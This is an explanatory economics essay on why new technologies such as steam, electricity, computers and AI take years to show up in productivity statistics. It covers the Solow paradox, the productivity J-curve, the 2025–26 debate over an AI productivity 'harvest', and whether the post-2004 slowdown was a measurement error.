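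Steam's lag was about 80 years if measured to the start of its strongest period, and about a hundred years if measured to the peak, as in Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*. These estimates leave out indirect gains, such as the economies of scale that better engines made possible in industrial towns. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals already served Birmingham and Manchester. The gains were probably larger afterwards, so including them would increase steam's total effect but not make it appear earlier.

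### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator, in a 1990 paper that economists still cite in debates about AI. He argued that electricity had taken about 40 years to transform factories and that computers might take similarly long. David and Wright (1999) give a more detailed history in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

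Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electric motors were driving factory machines a year later. Yet the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Will Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* puts the share at about 10 percent that year, rising to 80 percent by 1930.

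The way factories worked before electricity helps explain why adoption was slow. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole factory.

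Factories first used electricity to turn their existing shafts. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, installed motors in its basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now draw cheap power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before. Other manufacturers then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement known as unit drive, and removed the shafts.

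Unit drive allowed manufacturers to redesign the whole factory. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them and alter one department without shutting down the rest. According to figures Devine cites, output per unit of capital in American manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years.

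Many factory owners delayed switching to electricity because their steam plants still worked and replacing them early was unprofitable. Electricity from the large regional utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

The effect on productivity was large. Manufacturing TFP had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated inventions. In the whole private economy, TFP rose by about 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year.

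David and Wright credit changes in the labor market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and tried harder to keep good workers, who could make better use of the new machinery.

Britain's experience suggests that the same technology can have very different effects in different economies. British factories electrified quickly between the wars and had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. TFP growth in British manufacturing also rose, but only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. Britain had lost export markets, and its schools and apprenticeships provided fewer workers suited to the new factories.

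Evidence from individual factories makes it less likely that the timing of the American surge was a coincidence. Damron collected data covering North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity relative to those that did not.

### Solow's remark and the small stock of computers

Solow's famous line about the computer age comes from a review of *Manufacturing Matters*, a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. They claimed that programmable machines had revolutionised manufacturing, but said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth because the results would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow (1987), in *We'd Better Watch Out*, called this a "cop-out". He wrote that everyone felt there had been a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan.

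Solow objected to a claim that no statistics could count against. He did not predict that computers would fail. Anyone who now attributes weak growth figures to long lags is open to the same objection, unless they say what evidence would change their mind.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998), Jack Triplett, a former chief economist of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that American labour productivity grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1 percent a year after that. TFP growth fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent. Triplett assessed seven explanations for the paradox, several of which have returned in the debate over AI. Some economists thought that the gains needed more time, and others that computers were less productive than people believed. Others pointed out that computers were most common in industries such as finance, whose output is hard to measure.

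Stephen Oliner of the Federal Reserve Board and Daniel Sichel of the Brookings Institution had a simpler explanation: firms did not yet own many computers. Their 1994 paper, *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, found that the stock of computers had grown 18 to 37 percent a year since 1970. But computers lose their value quickly, and in 1993 they made up only 2 percent of the value of business equipment and buildings.

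An input that earns a small share of income adds little to output growth, even if it grows fast. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computers added 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth between 1970 and 1992. Since the stock of computers grew by about 28 percent a year on average, this estimate implies that they earned only about 0.6 percent of income. Triplett reports that even if computers had earned much higher returns than other equipment, they would have added only 0.3 or 0.4 points a year. On this view, people were puzzled mainly because they had expected too much from a small input.

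Oliner and Sichel also predicted that rapid growth in purchases of hardware and software would probably not cause a big pickup in output growth, because computers would remain a small share of the capital stock. The boom in growth began about a year later.

### The boom from 1995 to 2004

Crafts reproduces later growth accounts by Oliner and Sichel, which separate the effects of making information technology (IT) from those of using it. The contribution from using IT is capital deepening in computers, software and communications equipment, and the contribution from making it is total factor productivity growth in the industries that produced them.

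| Contribution to US labour productivity growth (points a year) | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Other capital | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Other TFP, including labour quality | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Productivity growth was 0.89 percentage points higher in 1996–2001 than in the early 1990s. Using IT accounts for 0.56 points of the increase and producing IT for 0.36, which together slightly exceed the total.

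The contribution from making IT is surprisingly large for industries that produced only about 2.5 percent of output. To add about 0.75 points a year, their own productivity must have grown by roughly 30 percent a year. Dourado's argument that media are too small a part of GDP to affect national productivity therefore also depends on how fast they improve. Part of the measured improvement in IT came from price indexes that adjust for the rising power of computers, but Crafts estimates that these indexes raised each of the two IT contributions by only about 0.1 points a year.

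The contribution from using IT is larger but less informative, because it is calculated by assuming that computers earn a normal return. If firms gained more than that by reorganising around computers, the extra gain would appear in other TFP, which fell from 0.61 to 0.47 points. In 1999 Robert Gordon still argued that the productivity rebound was confined to the manufacture of computers. The accounts for the first years of the boom therefore showed little sign of the kind of reorganisation that had raised factory productivity in the 1920s.

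Labour productivity growth fell from nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, although some economists have asked whether statisticians missed part of the later growth. The earlier surge in American manufacturing was also brief, with TFP growth falling from more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s to about 2 percent between 1929 and 1937.

### How the Federal Reserve read the data in the mid-1990s

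Official figures for 1995 and 1996 did not show labour productivity growth picking up. Members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee worried about inflation and a tight labour market, and standard economic models implied they should raise interest rates. Mary Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, explains why the Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, disagreed. Daly is president of the San Francisco Fed and began her career there during this period.

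Greenspan distrusted the productivity figures because they did not fit the surge in IT investment. If workers were producing more per hour than the figures showed, the economy could grow faster without pushing up prices, and higher interest rates would slow it needlessly. He looked for evidence in detailed industry data and in what executives told him. Retailers and wholesalers were using software to hold less stock, trucking companies were using GPS to reduce empty journeys, and manufacturers were using computer-assisted design to cut waste. The committee stayed patient about raising interest rates, and the economy kept growing strongly. Later revisions showed that productivity had started to accelerate before 1995.

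Greenspan's judgement was good, but his method would not always have worked. The stock of computers was growing by nearly 20 percent a year in the late 1980s. Anyone who dismissed the productivity figures because of that growth when Solow's review appeared would have waited about eight years for the boom. Daly also notes that deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices helped the economy in the 1990s, so strong growth with low inflation did not prove Greenspan's theory about computers.

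Economists outside the Fed took longer to recognise the change. In May 1998, Triplett still described the slowdown that began in 1973 as an unsolved puzzle, and gave a single average growth rate for the whole period since. By later estimates, the boom was already about three years old. Official figures for 2025 and 2026 could likewise fail to show a boom, though revisions can also remove an apparent one.

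### What could be inferred from the flat years

Reconstructed figures show that electric motors had done very little for manufacturing productivity by 1900. Electricity's main effect was still to come, since few factories used motors and most of those that did had kept their old layout. Steam had also done little for productivity before 1830, and its main effect came later. In both cases, slow growth was good evidence that the technology had had little effect so far, but poor evidence about its future effect.

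Between 1974 and 1990, making and using IT contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which was half of the total and more than steam had ever contributed. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) also judged IT's contribution before 1995 to be relatively large. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, called the productivity slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem." Total growth was slow because everything else contributed so little.

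A low national total does not prove that a technology is contributing little, so a sceptic about AI also needs an estimate of AI's own contribution. Most estimates so far are small, and they are better evidence for the sceptic's case than the total is.

### The technologies that are missing from the comparison

Steam, electricity and the computer appear in these comparisons because they succeeded. Atomic power and supersonic passenger flight also inspired great hopes, but few people cite them as precedents for AI. Leaving out the technologies that disappointed makes a long period with little effect on the statistics look like a normal stage on the way to success.

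Suppose that 20 technologies attract great hopes, that three of them eventually transform the economy, and that none affects national productivity in its first 15 years. A historian who studied only the three successes would find that each began with a long flat period, but the 17 failures began the same way. After 15 flat years, an observer should therefore give any one of the 20 technologies a 15 percent chance of success, the same as at the start.

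In a hypothetical group of 20 technologies, three eventually succeed, and one of those three raises productivity within the first 15 years. Two of the other 19 go on to succeed, so the chance of success after a flat period is about 11 percent, compared with 15 percent for the whole group. The historical record can explain why flat years do not rule out later success, but they are at best neutral evidence about a technology's future.

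David and Wright think that people in the 1990s had a good historical reason not to be disappointed in computers yet, but they reject the inference that a productivity surge had to follow. They also worry that economists apply the label "general purpose technology" too freely, since published lists already include lasers and flexible manufacturing. David later defended the comparison between electrification and computerisation against critics who thought the two had little in common. Even if they were very similar, the comparison would still leave out technologies that failed.

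Other evidence can help distinguish a technology that is slow to raise productivity from one that is failing. One sign of eventual success is a rapid fall in costs. The price of steam power in a textile mill fell by about 60 percent between 1830 and 1870, just as steam was becoming important. Another sign is that firms that reorganise around the technology gain a lot, even if many others that buy it gain little. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found this pattern for computers around 2000, according to the BBC. Similar evidence about AI would be more informative than another year of national figures.

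### How closely AI resembles the earlier technologies

The historical record does not provide a timetable, because the lags varied and their length depends on where one starts counting.

| Technology | Starting point | Large effect from about | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850 | 80 |
| Electricity | Discovery of the basic principles, 1830s | 1920 | 90 |
| Electricity | First sale of electric power, 1882 | 1920 | 40 |
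| Computers | First programs, about 1950 | 1995 | 45 |

The history of electricity can be cited to support either a short or a long wait for AI to transform the economy, depending on the starting date. Daly counts from the foundational AI research of the 1940s and 1950s, and so considers the transition well under way. A lag of 80 to 90 years from 1950 would put the large effect in the 2030s. But if the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is the equivalent of Edison's first sale of power, a lag of 40 years would put it in the 2060s.

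The size of the effects leaves less room for disagreement. Steam never added more than about 0.4 percentage points a year. IT contributed about 1.8 points a year at its peak, roughly 0.9 points more than in the early 1990s. In the 1920s, TFP in the American private economy grew by about 2 percent a year from all causes, so electricity cannot have added more than about 2 points through TFP unless something else was reducing TFP growth.

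Effects of this size can be hard to detect even after they arrive. If annual growth had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier illustration, steam's peak contribution of 0.38 points would have taken about 60 years to stand out, but that peak lasted only about 20 years. These precedents also don't support predictions that AI will raise annual growth by 5 points or more. Anyone making such a prediction needs to explain why AI would have a much larger effect than any of these technologies did.

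AI has the advantage that its users need little new equipment. An office worker can use a chatbot on an existing computer, whereas a manufacturer had to replace a working steam plant, and often the building too, to get the full benefit of electric motors. The heavy investment in AI goes into data centres, which a few companies build and many customers share. This removes a major cause of electricity's 40-year delay, although Sytsma warns that power supplies may expand too slowly for the data centres.

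Users still have to reorganise their work, however. Daly gives the example of banks that use AI to review loan documents, which saves time and money but leaves the rest of the application process unchanged, much as the mill at Taftville installed motors and kept its shafts. Cheap access could even encourage this kind of partial adoption, because a firm can add a chatbot without rethinking how it works, whereas a manufacturer paying for a new factory had good reason to reconsider its layout.

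### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI may shorten the lag by helping firms reorganise around it, which electric motors could not do. It can write software that connects an AI system to a company's records, show employees how to use the system, and draft new procedures for managers to test. Sytsma points out that the assistant in the customer-support study captured the best agents' methods and passed them on to others, which is a form of training. AI could also shorten the lag by speeding up research, including research on AI itself. Faster research might have made a great difference to steam, whose main problem for decades was that the engines were not good enough.

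How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. AI can probably help a lot if firms are waiting for better software or trained staff, but it can do less if they are waiting for regulators to act, contracts to expire or managers to accept the risk. Electrification in the United States gained momentum only after political changes allowed large regional utilities to develop, and better engineering alone could not have produced those changes.

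Firms that adopt a technology late can also copy those that went first. David and Wright think British factories caught up so quickly after a late start because they did not have to repeat the Americans' mistakes. AI might speed up such copying by helping firms adapt methods that have worked elsewhere, but companies often keep their best methods secret.

Researchers can test these possibilities well before national productivity responds. If AI is speeding up its own adoption, firms that started using it in 2026 should redesign their main processes sooner after starting than firms that started in 2023. Surveys that follow the same firms for several years could measure the difference. They would need to account for later firms having better models and more examples to copy, which would shorten the delay even if AI gave no direct help.

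## How unrecorded investment can depress measured productivity

Firms that reorganise around a new technology, as American manufacturers did around electric motors, spend money on it before they earn any from it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this spending distorts productivity statistics, lowering them at first and raising them later. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve. If they are right, measured productivity might stay low even while a technology is succeeding.

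### How the accounts miss an asset

Statisticians count a company's new office building as investment, which is part of GDP. When a company pays employees to redesign its procedures around AI, statisticians generally count the employees' hours as an input but record no asset as output, as Syverson explains in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group. Like the building, the redesigned procedures will be useful for years, so leaving them out of output makes measured productivity too low while the redesign is under way.

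The error later reverses. Once the new procedures help the company produce more, GDP includes the extra output. But statisticians never recorded the procedures as capital, so they cannot subtract the procedures' contribution when they calculate TFP, and it is counted as TFP instead. On a graph, measured TFP dips and then climbs above its starting point, like a J. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) credits the economist Larry Summers with noticing the resemblance to the J-curve in trade, where a fall in a country's currency worsens its trade balance before improving it.

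Data centres, chips and most purchased software already count as investment, so much of the spending on AI does not cause this error. The unrecorded investment is mainly the time people spend learning to use the technology and rearranging work around it.

An imaginary economy produces 100 units a year with a fixed amount of labour and equipment. In the second year, firms move 3 percent of these inputs from ordinary production to reorganisation. In the third year, firms return these inputs to ordinary production, and the new way of working adds 4 units.

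| Year | Measured output | Unrecorded investment | True output | Measured TFP growth (percent) | True TFP growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 97 | 3 | 100 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 104 | +7.2 | 0 |

True TFP does not grow in the third year. Complete accounts would count the new asset's services, worth 4 units, as an input, so output and inputs would both have risen by 4 percent. Output per hour is still 4 percent higher than in the first year, so people are better off, but complete accounts would record the gain as capital deepening.

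If firms had to spend 3 units every year to maintain the asset, measured output would settle at 101 instead of 104. Measured growth would then be accurate again, even though measured output would still omit 3 units of investment each year. Measured growth is wrong only while unrecorded investment or capital is changing relative to the rest of the economy.

### The equation

The relation in the paper can be written, in simplified form, as:

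measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (i × growth of unrecorded investment) + (u × growth of unrecorded capital)

Here *i* is the value of unrecorded investment and *u* is the income that unrecorded capital earns, both as shares of measured output. The first term in brackets is the output that statisticians miss, and the second is the input they miss.

For example, suppose true TFP grows by 1 percent a year. Early on, unrecorded investment equals 3 percent of output and grows by 20 percent a year, which takes 0.6 points off measured growth. Unrecorded capital earns 2 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year, which adds back 0.2 points, so measured TFP grows by 0.6 percent. Years later, unrecorded investment still equals 3 percent of output but grows by only 5 percent a year, which takes off 0.15 points. Unrecorded capital now earns 5 percent of output and still grows by 10 percent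 a year, which adds 0.5 points. Measured TFP then grows by about 1.35 percent, although true growth has not changed.

Statisticians usually credit recorded capital with all the income that does not go to labour, including some that unrecorded capital earns. The error in measured productivity growth therefore depends on how much faster unrecorded investment and capital grow than recorded capital.

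The equation also limits how much growth the J-curve can hide. Unrecorded investment has to rise by about 1 percent of output to hide one percentage point of growth for a year. If that added investment consists entirely of labour, and labour earns 65 percent of income, it would take up about 1.5 percent of working hours, or 37 minutes of a 40-hour week. That is plausible for firms that have just started to use AI, but hiding another point the following year would take another 37 minutes a week on top of the first.

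An AI boom that added 5 points a year would be much harder to hide. After three years, unrecorded investment would have to reach about 15 percent of output, or more than nine hours of every worker's week, which managers would almost certainly notice. The J-curve can therefore explain how productivity figures could be weak despite moderate gains from AI, but not how they could be weak if explosive growth had already begun.

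### Estimating the missing capital from share prices

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) infer this unrecorded investment from what investors pay for companies. Suppose two firms are alike except that one owns $10 million more software, and investors value that firm at $30 million more. The software explains $10 million of the difference. Under their method, the other $20 million is the value of unrecorded assets that came with the software, such as trained staff and better procedures.

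Economists regress the market values of many firms on each type of recorded asset. If market value is three dollars higher for each extra dollar of software, they assume that each dollar of software investment comes with two dollars of unrecorded investment. They then add the unrecorded investment to national output, add the capital it builds up to the inputs, and recalculate TFP.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that research and development spending hardly distorts measured productivity growth, even though investors may value it at more than it cost. When spending grows steadily for a long time, the unrecorded output and unrecorded input roughly cancel. Computers and software had a much larger effect. After adjusting for the investment that accompanied them, the researchers estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official figure. *The Productivity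 J-Curve*, a slide presentation of the research (Syverson 2022), attributes 3.7 percentage points of that gap to hardware, which leaves roughly 12 for software.

The software estimate is the largest but the least well supported. The paper lacks data on the information technology that individual firms owned, so it uses the multiplier from earlier research and tests several plausible values for software. Only the value above one dollar counts as unrecorded investment, so the estimate halves if investors value a dollar of software at two dollars instead of three.

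Even if the entire 15.9 percent gap had built up after 1995, it would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. That would matter for living standards, but it is well below the increases in growth in the boldest AI forecasts.

### Why the estimates differ between countries

Bounfour and colleagues applied the method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020, estimating the multiplier for software rather than assuming it. They found that official figures for the United States understated annual TFP growth by as much as 1.4 percentage points because of software. This was twice the largest gap in the original study for the years after 2006. When they also included research and organisational capital, the understatement reached 1.6 points in 2019. The understatement was much smaller in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan.

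The new multiplier also relies on weak data about individual firms. Bounfour and colleagues estimated a firm's software mainly by multiplying its total assets by the average share of software in its industry. Two retailers with equal assets would appear to own nearly the same amount of software, even if one had built an advanced ordering system and the other still used spreadsheets. The regression therefore cannot fully separate the value of software from the value of being a large firm in an industry that investors like.

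France invests almost as much in intangible assets as the United States (16 percent of value added, compared with 16.3 percent), yet the method finds little understatement of productivity there. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that French firms may spend less on reorganising around their software. But investors may also have paid more for American technology companies for reasons other than unrecorded investment.

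The method assumes that investors value productive assets correctly. A company with a near monopoly can be worth far more than its recorded assets because it charges high prices, without owning anything that makes the economy more productive. Share prices can also be too high. The regression includes a separate term for each year, which removes rises and falls that affect all companies equally, but it would not remove a bubble in the shares of companies with a lot of software.

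This assumption is a particular problem in a debate about AI. If investors expect large profits from AI, share prices rise, and the method treats part of the rise as evidence of investment that firms have already made. A sceptic who thinks investors expect too much has no reason to accept the result.

### Telling a J-curve from a failure

If the reorganisation in the imaginary economy had been useless, measured output would still have fallen to 97 in the second year, and the accounts would have been correct without a new asset. Someone who saw only the figures for those two years could not tell whether the reorganisation had worked.

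In a much earlier article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors wrote that the slowdown at the time "says nothing about future productivity growth." By the same reasoning, the slowdown didn't support optimism either.

Later growth is more informative, but a recovery alone would not show that the technology had worked. If firms abandoned the useless reorganisation and went back to their old methods, output would return from 97 to 100, which would look like productivity growth of 3.1 percent. The technology has succeeded only if measured productivity rises above the path it would have followed without the technology. Syverson notes that for other technologies the understatement could last well over a decade. Solow objected to claims that no statistics could count against. Defenders of the theory could avoid that objection only by stating in advance how large the later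 gain should be, and by when.

Records of individual firms could give an answer sooner. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites Census Bureau data on early users of industrial AI. Adoption disrupted production in the short run, but most firms improved in the medium term. The J-curve predicts this pattern, and the later improvement is evidence against the view that adoption brings only losses. However, the data are limited evidence about chatbots and AI agents, which firms use for very different work. An average over several years can also look better if the firms that struggled most have closed.

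*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that AI-assisted programming is now at the bottom of a J-curve, because firms have bought the tools but have not yet improved how they specify and check software. Chen and Stratton (2026) add some detail in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which uses 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding assistants and more independent agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the output of finished software did not rise to match. With agents, code reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

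An optimist can see this as a temporary bottleneck that firms will remove once they reorganise their reviews, while a sceptic can see it as a permanent drawback of using AI. If the optimist is right, review times at the firms that have used agents longest should fall and output should catch up, without a matching increase in the number of reviewers.

Statisticians could also measure the hidden investment directly by asking firms each year how many hours their staff spent on AI training and on redesigning work, and how much they paid consultants for the same purpose. If those hours were not rising, unrecorded investment could not explain weak TFP growth, even if share prices implied otherwise. The survey would not show whether firms spent the time and money well, so economists would need to link the answers to the same firms' later output.

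### Brynjolfsson's claim that the rise has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". Ma (2026) reports his evidence in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasts based on partial data put fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 3.7 percent. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent.

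The reduction in job growth affects productivity less than its size suggests. The 403,000 jobs are about 0.25 percent of American payroll employment, so if output and hours per job were unchanged, removing them would raise productivity by about a quarter of a percentage point.

The 3.7 percent estimate of GDP growth was far too high. Using the latest official figure of 0.2 percent instead lowers output in that quarter by almost 0.9 percent and average output for 2025 by about 0.2 percent.

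Official estimates of productivity growth in 2025 have all been below 2.7 percent. The first, in March 2026, was 2.2 percent, according to CME Group, and Reuters reported a revision to 2.1 percent later that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the figure to 2.3 percent in November, after the annual revision of GDP. It also raised its estimate for 2024, as the table of annual growth in the nonfarm business sector shows.

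| Year | Output (percent) | Hours worked (percent) | Labour productivity (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Growth of 2.3 percent is still well above the average of the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson was right that productivity was growing faster than it used to. But the revised figures do not show a take-off in 2025. Productivity grew more slowly than in 2024, as output growth fell and hours began to rise again. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes Brynjolfsson describing high output with "significantly lower labour input" as the hallmark of productivity growth. That description fits 2024, when hours did not grow, better than 2025.

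### Objections to the claim

Slow hiring can have causes other than AI. In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) pointed out that the labour force had hardly grown in 2025 either. Firms may have added few workers because few more were available. Slow labour force growth could still raise output per hour a little by leaving each worker with more equipment, but that increase would not mean that earlier investment in AI was paying off.

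The Decoder, a news site about AI, objected that the data were noisy and that GDP growth might reflect spending on AI infrastructure rather than gains from using AI. Torsten Slok of Apollo was undecided about the J-curve, writing "Maybe not." He found no sign of AI in profit margins or earnings forecasts for S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. If many ordinary businesses had begun to benefit from their investment, some of the gains should have reached their profits, unless competition had already forced them to pass those gains on to customers.

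Ma also describes evidence that supports Brynjolfsson's view. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communications technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment in the sector fell. Brown attributed earlier job cuts to overhiring in the pandemic but thought that AI was now contributing a great deal to productivity. Brynjolfsson had found a small group of "power users" who had automated whole processes with AI agents and finished in hours what used to take weeks. Such firms could be the first to reach the rising part of the curve. But Brynjolfsson accepted that many businesses still made minimal use of AI, and a small group would need very large gains to raise the national average noticeably.

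Light use of AI creates another problem for the harvest claim. If most firms have yet to reorganise, their unrecorded investment should still be growing, and the theory implies that measured productivity should still be too low. The economist Simone Lenzu took roughly this view in *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises*, a May 2026 post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Lenzu drew a J-curve, marked a point on it "Are we here?", and argued that AI was absorbing resources faster than it was generating returns. Part of the evidence was that the largest technology firms were spending more on capital investment than they earned from operations. But most of that spending is recorded in GDP, so it is little evidence of the unrecorded investment the theory depends on.

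Two economists could thus place the same country at different points on the curve within about three months. Syverson, who helped devise the theory, wrote in August that it was too early to know the country's position with much precision. A harvest phase would only partly support optimists who cite official figures, because measured TFP would then be growing faster than true TFP.

Brynjolfsson said that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Haver Analytics, a data company, finds that even four-quarter averages of productivity growth are volatile and that stable patterns begin to appear over eight quarters. The eight-quarter average was 2.4 percent at the end of 2025, and it never exceeded 2.0 percent in the decade before the pandemic. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated growth of 2.1 percent for the year to the third quarter, and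 in December it raised the estimate to 2.4 percent. Growth has therefore stayed at its higher rate since Brynjolfsson's article but has not risen further. The strong third quarter accounts for about half of the latest year's gain.

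## Whether the slowdown after 2004 was a measurement error

The J-curve depends on investment that statisticians fail to record. During the 2010s, a number of economists suspected a simpler problem, that official statistics were missing the benefits of smartphones, social media and online video. These technologies were spreading just as American productivity growth roughly halved after 2004. Several research teams tested this idea in detail, and their results show how much of the slowdown could plausibly be due to measurement error.

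### The size of the slowdown

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculates that labour productivity in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. The later rate was close to the 1.5 percent of 1974–1994, before the computer boom. Growth slowed before the 2008 financial crisis, so the recession cannot be the whole explanation.

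Other rich countries slowed too. Among 30 mostly advanced economies, average growth fell from 2.6 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.4 percent in 2005–2014, and growth slowed in every country but Spain. Frey (2025), in *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle*, puts the rate for advanced economies at about 0.8 percent over the past decade, down from roughly 2 percent in the 1990s.

Syverson cautiously estimates that American GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, if annual productivity growth had not fallen by 1.5 percentage points. The published version of the paper (Syverson 2017) raises the missing output to $3 trillion or more.

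### Gordon's explanation and the cost of new ideas

Robert Gordon gave the best-known explanation for slow productivity growth in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He argues that electricity, engines and sanitation changed almost every part of daily life, including what people ate, how they heated their homes, how far they could travel and whether their children survived. Since about 1970, progress has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information processing, which make up a much smaller part of life. A kitchen or a car from 1970 works much as a modern one does.

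In a comment published with Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf's *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), Gordon describes the boom of 1995–2004 as a one-time conversion, in which offices replaced typewriters, calculating machines and file cabinets with computers and software. In his view, growth returned to its old rate once the conversion was complete.

The same history supports a more hopeful reading. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, describes long waves in which a general purpose technology brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth, then its effect fades until another technology takes over. Gordon and the wave theorists agree about why growth slowed but disagree about whether it will recover, and the figures for 2004–2015 could not show which view was right.

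New ideas have also become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one contributes. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the whole economy growing at a constant rate, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). This implies that each researcher's contribution is falling by about 5 percent a year.

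Falling research productivity helps explain how a society can invent a great deal and still grow slowly. But it does not explain a sudden fall in growth in 2004 well, because research productivity had been declining for decades, including during the boom. The economy-wide estimate also relies on official growth figures, so if those figures miss some growth, the estimate understates what researchers achieve. The result for chips does not have this weakness, since engineers can count transistors without a price index.

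### Why the error would have to grow

Everyone in this debate accepts that official figures miss some of the value of free services and better quality. But they also did before 2004, and an error of constant size lowers measured growth equally in every period, so it can't produce a slowdown.

The table starts from Syverson's figures and adds three hypothetical errors.

| Growth in output per hour (percent a year) | 1995–2004 | After 2004 | Slowdown (points) |
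|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| True, if statisticians miss 0.5 points in both periods | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| True, if the error grows from 0.5 to 1.0 points | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| True, if the error grows from 0.5 to 2.0 points | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

Measurement error can explain the whole slowdown only if the error grew by the full 1.5 points after 2004. A constant error still matters for other questions, such as the level of output. If statisticians miss half a point of growth a year for 30 years, output ends up 16 percent higher than they think.

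Measurement errors in earlier decades were large. Byrne and colleagues note that mobile phones and video recorders entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, by which time their prices had fallen by around 80 percent. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, which reviewed the index for the US Senate, estimated that it missed at least half a percentage point a year of quality improvement from new goods. Looking further back, Gordon notes that GDP gave no value to getting clean water from a tap instead of carrying it in a pail, or to the fall in infant mortality from 22 percent of births in 1890 to about 1 percent in 1950.

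Gordon also points out that productivity growth has changed pace three times since the Second World War. For measurement error to explain all three changes, it would have had to grow by about 1.5 percentage points after 1973, shrink by as much in 1995 and grow again in 2004, although statisticians' methods stayed much the same. This makes measurement error unlikely to be the whole explanation but does not rule it out, because the same methods can miss more when different products are arriving, and only measurement could show whether they did.

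### Computers, software and imports

Byrne and colleagues replaced the official price indexes for information technology with better ones and recalculated growth before and after 2004. Co-author John Fernald produces the utilisation-adjusted TFP series.

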